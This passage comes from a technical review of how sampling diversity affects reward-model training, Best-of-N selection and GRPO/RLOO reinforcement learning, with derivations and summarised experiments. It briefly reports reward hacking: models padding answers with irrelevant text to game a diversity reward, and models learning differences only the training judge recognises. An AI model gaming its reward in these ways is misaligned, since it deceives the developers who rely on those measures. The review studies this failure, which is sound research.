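where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of the weights and $D(z)$ is the margin of error for the pair's score difference. The first term is large if the two answers differ in features that earlier pairs have barely tested. The second is small if the answers currently seem about equally good. Once the estimated difference exceeds the margin of error, the preferred answer is fairly certain and the pair needs no more labels.

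Several earlier methods use only the first term and so keep testing features whose effect is already clear. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d features, each tested by its own pair, where all the weights are 1 except one small weight, $\epsilon$. A method that uses only the margin of error needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every preference right, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

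They tested the rule on HH-RLHF with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, unchanged except for a new final layer, so the reward was a weighted sum of features, as in the theory. Over 50 runs, the rule gave more accurate reward models than five other ways of choosing pairs, including random choice.

The competing methods' results show why both terms matter. D-optimal design, which selects for varied features and ignores the labels already collected, did well at first but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs that currently seem closest, started slowly but nearly caught up. In an artificial dataset where all the close pairs differed in the same hidden feature, uncertainty sampling used its labels on that one feature and did far worse than the other methods.

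Zhao and Jun also used their reward models for Best-of-N, and their results are the most direct evidence here that the choice of training pairs affects the returned answer. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers, and each reward model picked one. Two larger reward models then scored the picks. On average, both gave higher scores to answers picked by models trained with the new rule than to those picked by models trained with any of the five rival methods, at three different numbers of labels. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Every method chose from the same existing pairs, so the test doesn't show how much a reward model would gain if developers generated more varied answers.

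## Do varied samples help when a model is trained against a reward?

A bad candidate in Best-of-N only wastes the compute used to generate it, but in reinforcement learning it also affects training, because the model learns from the contrast between better and worse answers in its rollout group. Varied groups might provide more contrast, or they might train the model on answers it would never write by itself. Unless otherwise noted, the results below are measurements of the trained model's behaviour.

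### When every answer earns the same reward

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of $\log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make answer $y_i$ more likely. Leaving aside the KL penalty and the limits on step size, GRPO and RLOO both move the parameters along

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i,$$

where G is the size of the group and $A_i$ the advantage. If every answer earns the same reward r, the mean of the group is r, and so is the mean of the other G − 1 answers. Each advantage is then r − r = 0. GRPO would have to divide zero by zero, so programs add a small constant to the standard deviation, and the advantage stays at zero. The whole sum vanishes, whatever the answers contain.

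Suppose a verifier gives each answer 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability $p$. Eight independent answers all get the same reward with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.5 and 43% when $p$ is 0.9. If the eight answers are instead four copies each of two independent answers, the probability is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 50% and 82% for the same values of $p$.

This kind of copying happens only when the sampler makes the answers depend on one another, for example by developing several answers from one opening. Ordinary draws are independent, so the first formula applies to them. They produce uniform groups mainly when p is close to 0 or 1.

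Spreading the draws has a limited effect here. With p = 0.9, distributing the failures as evenly as possible would still leave 20% of groups uniform, compared with 43% for independent draws. With p = 0.99, the figures are 92.0% and 92.3%. On such prompts, as with coverage on hard problems, only a change in p helps much.

### A group needs differences in content too

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so subtracting the group's average gradient $\bar g$ from every $g_i$ leaves the sum unchanged:

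$$\sum_i A_i\, g_i = \sum_i A_i\,(g_i - \bar g).$$

Eight identical texts would therefore teach the model nothing even if a faulty verifier gave them different rewards. With right and wrong answers, and $\hat p$ for the share that is right, GRPO's update becomes

$$\hat g = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

The square root depends only on the rewards, while the bracket depends on the content of the answers. When one answer in eight is right, the square root is at 66% of its maximum. RLOO uses $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ instead, which is at 44% of its maximum. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a related upper bound. Without a KL term, the size of GRPO's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so varied rewards allow a large update but don't guarantee one.

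Near-duplicates among the right answers make $\bar g_{\text{right}}$ less precise, since four copies give about as much information as one. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) therefore argues for removing similar answers before the update, adding that they give too much weight to the model's most frequent ways of reasoning. But the standard objective is meant to weight answers by how often the model writes them, so removing the frequent ones changes the objective as well as saving compute.

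Similar answers can also be useful when their rewards differ. If two solutions match until an arithmetic slip in one of them, the gradients from the shared text cancel, and the update comes from the slip and what follows it.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but it may give them nearly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this case. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one language model's answers to a prompt. Let V be the average of this variance over the training prompts before training starts. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

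$$V^{-1/3}.$$

The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still score them almost equally, so training against an accurate reward model can still be slow. In a simplified setting where every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, the paper proves that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and can be fast with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, provided it scores one good answer far above the rest. The same reward model may also give widely spread scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

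To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A strong existing reward model supplied the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's pairs and pairs sampled from Pythia, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its rankings. They put all the rewards on the same scale.

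| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's own pairs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's pairs | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward did worse than one of the imitations. After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but produce slow improvement, but the researchers ran each training three times and found similar results with other models.

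Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner under the imitation reward models and could fall. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match.

The theorem supports diverse decoding less than it may seem to, because V describes the answers the model would ordinarily write. A decoder that spreads out the sampled answers does not change V, though it may give a better estimate of the gradient.

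GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify small differences. Suppose a reward model gives four of eight paraphrases a score of 0.70 and the other four 0.71. GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would for four wrong answers scored 0 and four right answers scored 1. RLOO assigns the paraphrases ±0.006, compared with ±0.57 for the wrong and right answers. Under GRPO with a learned reward, near-duplicates can therefore produce a full-sized update towards whichever wording the reward model scores higher. Discarding groups with equal rewards doesn't prevent this, because the scores aren't equal.

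### Discarding uniform groups

A verifier often gives every answer to a prompt the same reward, and this happens more often as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that therefore uses dynamic sampling. The system samples 16 answers to each prompt, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full.

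The developers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, added one at a time, raised this to 42%, and then adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. That eight-point gain is large, equal to 2.4 more problems solved per attempt, averaged over 32 attempts. But dynamic sampling was added after the other changes, so the gain doesn't show how much it would improve ordinary GRPO by itself.

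The cost depends on how hard the prompts are. For a program that keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a right and a wrong answer, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number of answers as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the average number of samples needed to get both a right and a wrong answer is 3 when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.9 and about 100 when p is 0.99. DAPO doesn't keep sampling the same prompt. If a group of answers is all right or all wrong, it discards the group and moves on to another prompt. With groups of 16, it would need about 1.2 groups for each one it keeps if every prompt had a p of 0.9, and 6.7 if every p were 0.99. Its developers report that total training time hardly changed, since the longest answers determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer updates.

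*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) disagrees, finding that dynamic sampling adds substantial computation without guaranteeing better results. Its explanation is less convincing than its warning about computation, because in its example the filter removes the correct answers to a prompt and leaves the inferior ones, whereas DAPO's rule keeps or drops all the answers sampled for a prompt together.

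Other methods try to avoid generating uniform groups. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) divides a fixed number of answers unequally among the prompts to raise the lowest reward variance in the batch. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once it has a correct answer. If none appears, it replaces one of the incorrect answers with a correct one saved from earlier in training.

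### Keeping the answers with the most varied rewards

A developer can also generate a large group of answers and train on only part of it, since hardware can generate many answers in parallel more easily than it can update the model on them. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) keep the set of m answers whose rewards have the highest variance. They prove that this set always consists of some number of answers from the top of the reward ranking and the rest from the bottom. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the set is half right and half wrong if there are enough of each. If only 6 of 64 answers are right and the program keeps 16, it takes the 6 right ones and 10 wrong ones.

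They tested the method with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry. In all six settings, it reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. But in four of them, ordinary GRPO generated only an eighth to a half as many answers per prompt, so those comparisons mix the effect of better selection with that of a larger pool. A larger pool helps by itself. If each answer has a 2% chance of being correct, 16 answers are all wrong 72% of the time, and 64 answers are all wrong 27% of the time.

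Another test on GSM8K isolated the effect of the selection rule by giving every rule a pool of the same size. Keeping the set of answers with the most varied rewards worked better than keeping random answers, answers spaced evenly across the range of rewards, or only the answers with the highest rewards. The weaker result from keeping only the highest rewards fits the formula for the update, because a group of correct answers includes no wrong ones for comparison.

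The reward included up to two points for correct formatting and one for a correct answer, so some of the variance that the rule maximised may have come from differences in formatting.

With a reward of 1 or 0, this selection is fairly harmless in theory. If the program chooses at random among the right answers and among the wrong ones, $\bar g_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ have the same expected values as they would without selection. The selection changes how much each prompt contributes to the update, but not the expected direction of its contribution. The same is true of dropping uniform groups, which contribute nothing.

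That argument fails for a learned reward model. Its scores are continuous, so keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers removes all the middling ones and keeps any that the reward model badly overrates. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with verifiable answers.

### Drawing more varied rollouts

All these methods use the answers that the model ordinarily writes. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, instead change how the answers begin. A mathematical solution usually opens with a word such as "First" or "To", and models strongly favour particular ones. In tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most likely opening token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely had 0.0013%. Yet solutions forced to start with the twentieth token were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the most likely token.

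REFT picks four of the twenty most likely opening tokens at random and starts an equal share of the group's samples with each. The model then continues as usual. The continuations differed more in meaning than ordinary ones, even when the opening token was removed before the comparison.

The table compares training methods for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, all using GRPO, a verifier and eight answers per prompt. Both result columns describe the trained model.

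| How the program drew the training answers | Accuracy, one answer | Coverage, 64 answers | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84.5% | 98.6% | 1.00 |
| REFT | 86.3% | 99.4% | 1.00 |
| Higher temperature at uncertain tokens | 85.7% | 98.0% | 1.34 |
| A different temperature for each answer | 85.1% | 98.3% | 3.80 |
| Branching at uncertain tokens | 84.6% | 97.7% | 4.81 |

With 1,319 test problems, chance can easily move accuracy by a point, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The gain from REFT is more credible because it persisted across three training runs with different random seeds, and average accuracy also rose for other models and on programming tasks. The other three methods raised accuracy slightly but left coverage below that of ordinary GRPO.

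Kim and No's results also bear on whether variety helps through differences in reward or in meaning. With REFT, the share of uniform groups was sometimes about the same as under ordinary sampling, but fewer of the groups were all wrong. The number of usable groups therefore can't explain the whole gain. Weaker reinforcement of the favourite opening can't explain the whole gain either, because excluding the first token from the loss barely improved ordinary GRPO (84.6%) and left most of REFT's advantage in place (85.8%).

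*R$^2$PO* (2026) reports a similar result using one policy to generate training answers and another to answer users. On GSM8K, its answers formed more clusters by meaning and earned higher rewards than GRPO's, while the variance of the rewards stayed about the same. Both studies suggest that the content of the answers matters beyond its effect on reward variance, but neither held the rewards fixed. A model that learns faster for any reason will also produce fewer groups of answers that are all wrong.

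### SemDiD's training runs

Shi and colleagues used SemDiD, their method for steering answers apart in embedding space, to generate rollouts for the training algorithms GRPO, RLOO and Iterative-RLHF, which repeatedly trains a model on its own scored answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1B with 5 to 60 answers per prompt.

On GSM8K, the reward came from a program that checked the final answer. On TL;DR, a set of posts to summarise, it came from a learned reward model that scored the summaries. After training, a separate model, o1-mini, compared the trained model's summaries with the untrained model's. The table gives the best results with SemDiD.

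| Model and task | Reward in training | Iterative-RLHF | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy | Verifier | 85.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Pythia-1B, GSM8K accuracy | Verifier | 71.7% | 72.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TL;DR win rate | Learned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Pythia-1B, TL;DR win rate | Learned | 61.5% | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Shi and colleagues report accuracy up to 2.1 points higher than the best alternative way of generating answers, with training converging in about 15% fewer steps. The methods hardly differed with 5 answers per prompt, but the gap widened with more answers. Diverse beam search and determinantal beam search also beat independent sampling. Only the TL;DR runs in this section test whether more varied rollouts help under a learned reward. Their use of a separate judge makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit the reward model.

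The evidence is weak. The paper gives no error bars or repeated runs with different seeds, and argues that the number of tasks and algorithms makes up for this. Two runs of the same method might differ by 2.1 points on GSM8K, which is about 28 problems. In an ablation with GRPO and 25 answers per prompt, removing one component at a time lowered accuracy from 81.6% to between 79.3% and 80.5%, and single runs can't reliably rank differences that small.

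The absolute scores raise further doubts. Kim and No measured 88.5% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training it, slightly above SemDiD's best trained result, and 91.1% after ordinary GRPO with eight answers per prompt. Shi and colleagues may have started from the base model, and prompts and decoding settings also affect such scores, but a two-point gain means less when the baseline is low. The 72.9% for Pythia-1B is surprisingly high, because it nearly matches the 73.2% that Kim and No measured for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a newer model three times the size.

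Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers producing fewer groups with equal rewards. If so, for prompts of moderate difficulty, the benefit should be largest in small groups. When each answer succeeds with probability 0.9, independent sampling gives equal rewards in 59% of groups of 5 but 0.5% of groups of 50, so at the larger size there are very few such groups for variety to prevent.

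The explanation works better for prompts the model has nearly mastered. If SemDiD raised the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the share of usable groups would rise from 5% to 10% with 5 answers per group, and from 40% to 64% with 50. Counting the uniform groups at each difficulty would show whether this happened.

If generation takes up most of the training time, SemDiD's slower generation also outweighs the savings from 15% fewer training steps. Based on the Best-of-N tests, SemDiD generates an estimated nine tokens for every token it returns, so 60 SemDiD answers require about as much generation as 530 ordinary ones. A fairer baseline would sample 530 ordinary answers and train on the 60 with the most varied rewards, as Xu and colleagues do. For a prompt with p = 0.99, 530 ordinary answers would almost always include a failure, while 60 would include one only 45% of the time.

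### Does an altered decoder bias the gradient?

The update formula assumes that the answers come from the model being trained. Answers from any other sampler are off-policy, and the gradient is biased if they are treated as the model's own.

The bias isn't always harmful. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and that A works 60% of the time and B 50%. In a large group, the expected push towards A, before dividing by the standard deviation, is the product of the two methods' shares and the difference in their success:

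$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.009.$$

If a sampler uses the two methods equally often, the push toward the better method grows to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Now suppose the sampler also discards weak continuations, which raises B's success rate to 70% and leaves A's unchanged. The push becomes −0.025, towards B, although B is still the worse method when the model works alone. Changing how often each method appears is therefore safer than changing how well the model carries it out. REFT mostly changes how often methods appear, while SemDiD changes both because it chooses among continuations at every step.

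The standard correction multiplies each answer's gradient by an importance weight, $\pi(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$, where q is the sampler's distribution. This removes the bias but also much of the intended effect. REFT uses each of the twenty openings with probability 1/20. If the model would choose an opening 0.0013% of the time, the weight is 0.00026, so an answer with that opening barely affects the update. Kim and No leave out the correction for this reason, and in their runs the reward did not collapse and the gradient did not spike.

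In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), by contrast, training failed without importance weights. The model wrote its practice answers with hints in the prompt, then learned from them as if it had seen no hints. The gradients grew, and the reward eventually collapsed. With importance weights, training remained stable. The difference may arise because a hint affects every token of an answer, while REFT intervenes only at the first token.

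*REX-RAG* (2025) derives the error that arises when a sampler inserts some text and lets the model write the rest. Without correction, the inserted tokens get too much weight and the model's own tokens get too little.

Importance weights also have problems. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that exact weights can make training unstable when the sampler differs a lot from the model, and that approximate weights can still improve the model if the sampler is close to it. GRPO programs usually weight each token separately. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that this adds noise without correcting the distribution, because the reward is given for the whole answer. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) points out that weights don't change which answers the program drew, so the sampler still determines the mean and standard deviation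 used to compute every advantage.

SemDiD would be hard to correct by any of these methods because the probability of one of its answers depends on random directions, discarded continuations and the other answers in the group. Shi and colleagues describe no correction.

The dependence between answers causes another bias. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the expected update unchanged only if the other answers' rewards are independent of the answer in question. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that break this condition because they depend on the whole group, and finds that larger groups don't solve the problem. SemDiD scores each answer separately but also breaks the condition, because it steers the answers away from one another. Its runs improved the models despite the combined bias, but there is no corrected run to show how much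 the bias reduced the improvement.

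## Can a model be trained to keep its candidates diverse?

A developer who plans to use Best-of-N after training needs variety in the trained model's answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared a Qwen2.5 model's correct solutions before and after GRPO. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the solutions differed less from one another in equations, wording and embeddings after training. On GSM8K, embedding diversity halved from 0.032 to 0.016.

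### Narrowing spreads to unsolved questions

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tracked this loss of diversity during training. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO and kept a running count of the distinct final answers each model gave to each training question. For comparison, it drew the same number of answers from the original models, without GRPO training. The GRPO-trained models solved more questions early on, but the original models eventually overtook them and also gave more distinct answers.

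The gap appeared even on questions the model had never solved. A group with no correct answer doesn't update the model, so its answers to those questions would have stayed as varied as before if training on one question didn't affect the others. Song and colleagues conclude that when a model concentrates on a few answers to the questions it can solve, its answers to the rest become less varied too. The comparison is slightly uneven because the trained and untrained models had different questions left to solve.

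### Bonuses for rare answers

Even with a large number of samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, so a program can count them. If answer a to question x has occurred N(x, a) times during training, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}.$$

The program adds a small multiple of this to the answer's advantage as a bonus. It leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update so the model can't get the bonus just by changing the number at the end.

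The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test results. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a bonus if it has occurred fewer than four times and a penalty if it has occurred more than four times.

A bonus based on counts over the whole of training doesn't guarantee variety within a group, because eight copies of a rare answer would all earn it. Song and colleagues therefore also tried penalising an answer for each copy of it in the current group. In groups of eight, this raised the number of different answers to unsolved questions from 4.8 to 5.4 and left the number for solved questions at 2.3.

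The table shows coverage with 32 answers, averaged over four mathematics test sets and three training runs.

| Model and training problems | GRPO, end of training | Penalty for copies, end | GRPO, best checkpoint | Penalty for copies, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 39.5% | 42.6% | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama, DAPO's problems | 36.2% | 41.0% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen, MATH | 59.3% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
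| Qwen, DAPO's problems | 58.0% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 63.1% |

The penalty preserved coverage in long runs, but stopping GRPO at the right time would have given about the same coverage without it. The penalty improved the accuracy of a single answer even at the best checkpoints, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

### Preference pairs that favour unusual answers

Counting final answers doesn't work for stories or advice. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead changed how a developer picks pairs for DPO. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

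1. The program samples a set of answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model.
2. It puts the answers near the top of the score range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. A setting, $\rho$, determines how much of the range each pool covers.
3. From the top pool it takes the most unusual answer, and from the bottom pool the most common one.
4. It trains the model with the ordinary DPO loss to prefer the unusual good answer to the common bad one.

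With $\rho$ at 0%, the method is DPO on the best and worst answers. It can measure how unusual an answer is with the model's probability for that answer, the frequency of the answer's words, or an LLM judge.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. It named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Among outputs in the right format, the share of different values averaged 24% before training, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods trained on fresh samples. Less than half of the original model's 10,000 outputs were in the right format, so these shares understate DivPO's improvement over it. The average number of different values rose from about 1,100 before training to about 5,400 after DivPO. Average reward was about the same after DPO and DivPO.

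This was an easy case, since any correctly formatted person was acceptable and the model could avoid common names without penalty. In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO produced 74.6% more different words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. When the untrained Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story, the advantage shrank to 15% more different words. Common words such as "the" limit how far that measure can rise, and stories with different words can still have the same plot. These tests measured the trained model's behaviour and didn't include selecting a best answer.

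### Rewarding the volume that answers span

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward a group of answers for how much of the embedding space it covers. Their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), borrows from determinantal point processes, which are random ways of choosing a set that favour sets of dissimilar items. Let $\phi(y)$ be an answer's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let L be the matrix of similarities $L_{ij} = \phi(y_i)\cdot\phi(y_j)$. The diversity of the group is the determinant of L. For two answers with similarity s,

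$$\det L = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

For two answers, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are their embeddings. A similarity of 0.6 gives a determinant of 0.64, a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, and two identical answers give zero because the parallelogram has no area. For more answers, the determinant is the squared volume of the corresponding solid.

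The average distance between answers can be high despite such copies. If four answers are two pairs of copies with nothing in common between the pairs, the average cosine distance is still 0.67, but the determinant is zero. In a test where models recommended a city to visit, training with GRPO converged on one city. Rewarding average distance produced mostly two cities, and rewarding the determinant produced a much wider range.

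The full objective for k answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. The logarithm goes to minus infinity when two answers coincide, so in practice Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix to L. They then credit each answer with the amount it adds to the group's score:

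$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I_k)}{\det(L_{-i} + I_{k-1})}.$$

Here $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without answer i. If three answers are identical, a fourth copy gets $0.22\alpha$ and an entirely unrelated answer gets $0.69\alpha$.

The table gives reward-model scores on Dolly, a set of general instructions. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with only the reward. The entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over more tokens. The best of ten is the answer that Best-of-10 would return if this reward model made the selection.

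| Training | Average answer | Best of ten | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.65 | 8.39 | 2.74 |
| Entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 | 2.99 |
| DQO, $\alpha$ = 1 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 2.82 |
| DQO, $\alpha$ = 2 | 5.42 | 8.69 | 3.27 |

With $\alpha = 1$, most of DQO's advantage came from a better average answer, and the gain from selection hardly changed. With $\alpha = 2$, DQO's average fell below PPO's, but its best of ten stayed well above PPO's, so the wider spread more than made up for the lower average. The entropy bonus also widened the spread, but it lowered average quality too much. Since the scores come from the kind of reward used in training, they don't measure whether people would prefer the selected answers.

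On GSM8K, DQO raised coverage with ten answers from GRPO's 87.9% to 91.2%, while single-answer accuracy stayed about the same (76.3% against 76.8%). The entropy bonus did better on both measures, at 92.6% and 77.0%. A method that rewards unlikely answers produced by far the most varied wording but had the lowest coverage, at 80.4%.

When a verifier supplied the reward on mathematics problems, the model also learned to exploit DQO by adding irrelevant text after the correct answer, which made its answers look different from one another. Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward model for mathematics too.

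### Rewarding surprise at the next token

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reward at each token instead of comparing finished answers. A small network predicts how the language model's internal representation of the text will change when it adds the next token. If $h_{t+1}$ is the actual representation and $\hat h_{t+1}$ the prediction, the curiosity reward is

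$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the token was the model's most likely choice,} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h_{t+1} - h_{t+1}\| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The network keeps learning, so it gets better at predicting continuations that the model uses often, and the curiosity reward for them shrinks. The reward model's score and a KL penalty still apply, which discourages the model from producing nonsense to get curiosity rewards.

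Sun and colleagues tested four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on summaries and general instructions. Compared with ordinary RLHF, curiosity training raised a measure of distinct word sequences by 9% to 40%, but lowered the average similarity of embeddings by only 2% to 6%. Gemma-2B's summaries, for example, regained 37% of the lexical diversity that RLHF had removed and 18% of the semantic diversity. Reward-model scores changed little, by −0.03 to +0.16. On a separate ten-point test, GPT-4 rated single answers from the curiosity-trained models 0.1 to 0.5 points higher. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether curiosity training improved Best-of-N results.

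*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reverses the usual priorities by maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, while keeping quality above a minimum level. Its models gave more varied answers than models trained with RLHF, at competitive quality.

### More varied text, fewer approaches

Lee and colleagues tested whether such methods preserve different ways of solving a problem. They compared DQO with two versions of DIVER, one that rewards differences in wording and one that rewards distinct equations. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B after 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. Accuracy and coverage are measured on OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems. The last column gives the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to easier problems from MATH.

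| Training | Accuracy, one answer | Coverage, 32 answers | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 28.4% | 65.1% | 1.71 |
| DQO | 25.8% | 63.0% | 1.69 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.8% | 66.5% | 1.61 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 65.2% | 1.75 |

DIVER kept its own measures of diversity high, but its number of approaches fell well below the untrained model's and was no higher than GRPO's. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DQO and both versions of DIVER covered fewer approaches than GRPO. Every method also reduced the number of approaches according to a second LLM judge.

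To see where DIVER's variety in wording came from, Lee and colleagues split the average distance between solutions into two parts. If a share a of the pairs use the same approach, with average distance $\mu_{\text{same}}$, and the other pairs have average distance $\mu_{\text{diff}}$, the overall average is

$$a\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-a)\,\mu_{\text{diff}}.$$

Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the increase came from greater distances between candidates that used the same approach. This figure alone is limited evidence that DIVER was rewarding new wording for old methods. If 80% of the pairs shared an approach and all distances grew equally, those pairs would account for 80% of the increase anyway. The fall in the number of approaches is stronger evidence.

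Different measures of diversity also gave conflicting results in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*. A method called R1-Zero-Div raised the score for distinct equations on GSM8K from 0.59 to 0.99, but its solutions had less lexical diversity than the untrained model's on five of six benchmarks.

Coverage nevertheless rose under every training method in the table. One reason is that each answer to a hard problem became much more likely to be correct. The count of approaches comes from problems that every 3-billion-parameter model had solved at least 16 times, where losing an approach hardly affects coverage. So the results don't show that losing approaches was harmless. A model that had kept them might have covered more of the hard problems.

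### Letting a judge count the approaches

The obvious remedy is to reward the use of different approaches directly. Lee and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to sort the correct solutions in each rollout group by approach. In one version of the reward, each correct solution earned $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of correct solutions in the group that used the same approach. Eight correct solutions then earn a total of 2.8 if they all use one approach and 5.7 if they are split equally among four.

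Training with this reward made the problem worse. GPT-5.2, which played no part in training, counted 1.43 to 1.50 approaches for models trained with three versions of the reward, compared with 1.79 for a GRPO run and 2.30 for the untrained model. Qwen, the training judge, counted 1.66 to 1.79 for the same reward-trained models. Before training, GPT-5.2 had counted more approaches than Qwen, but afterwards it counted fewer. The paper concludes that the model learned to produce differences that only the training judge would recognise.

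The reversal supports that explanation, but the reward also failed by its own standard. Even the Qwen judge counted fewer approaches after training with the reward than in the untrained model (2.03), and about as many as after GRPO (1.70). Coverage with 32 answers was 64.3% to 66.2%, compared with 64.4% for GRPO. Each version of the reward had only one reported run, on a single small model, so a better judge or a stronger reward might still work.

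### Varied examples before reinforcement learning

A developer can also act earlier, by choosing varied solutions for supervised fine-tuning. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) describe each solution by its sequence of steps. Simple rules label the steps and turn their frequency, position and order into a list of numbers. From one pool of correct solutions, the researchers built two sets of equal size, a diverse set covering many kinds of sequence and a similar set drawn from one dense region. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

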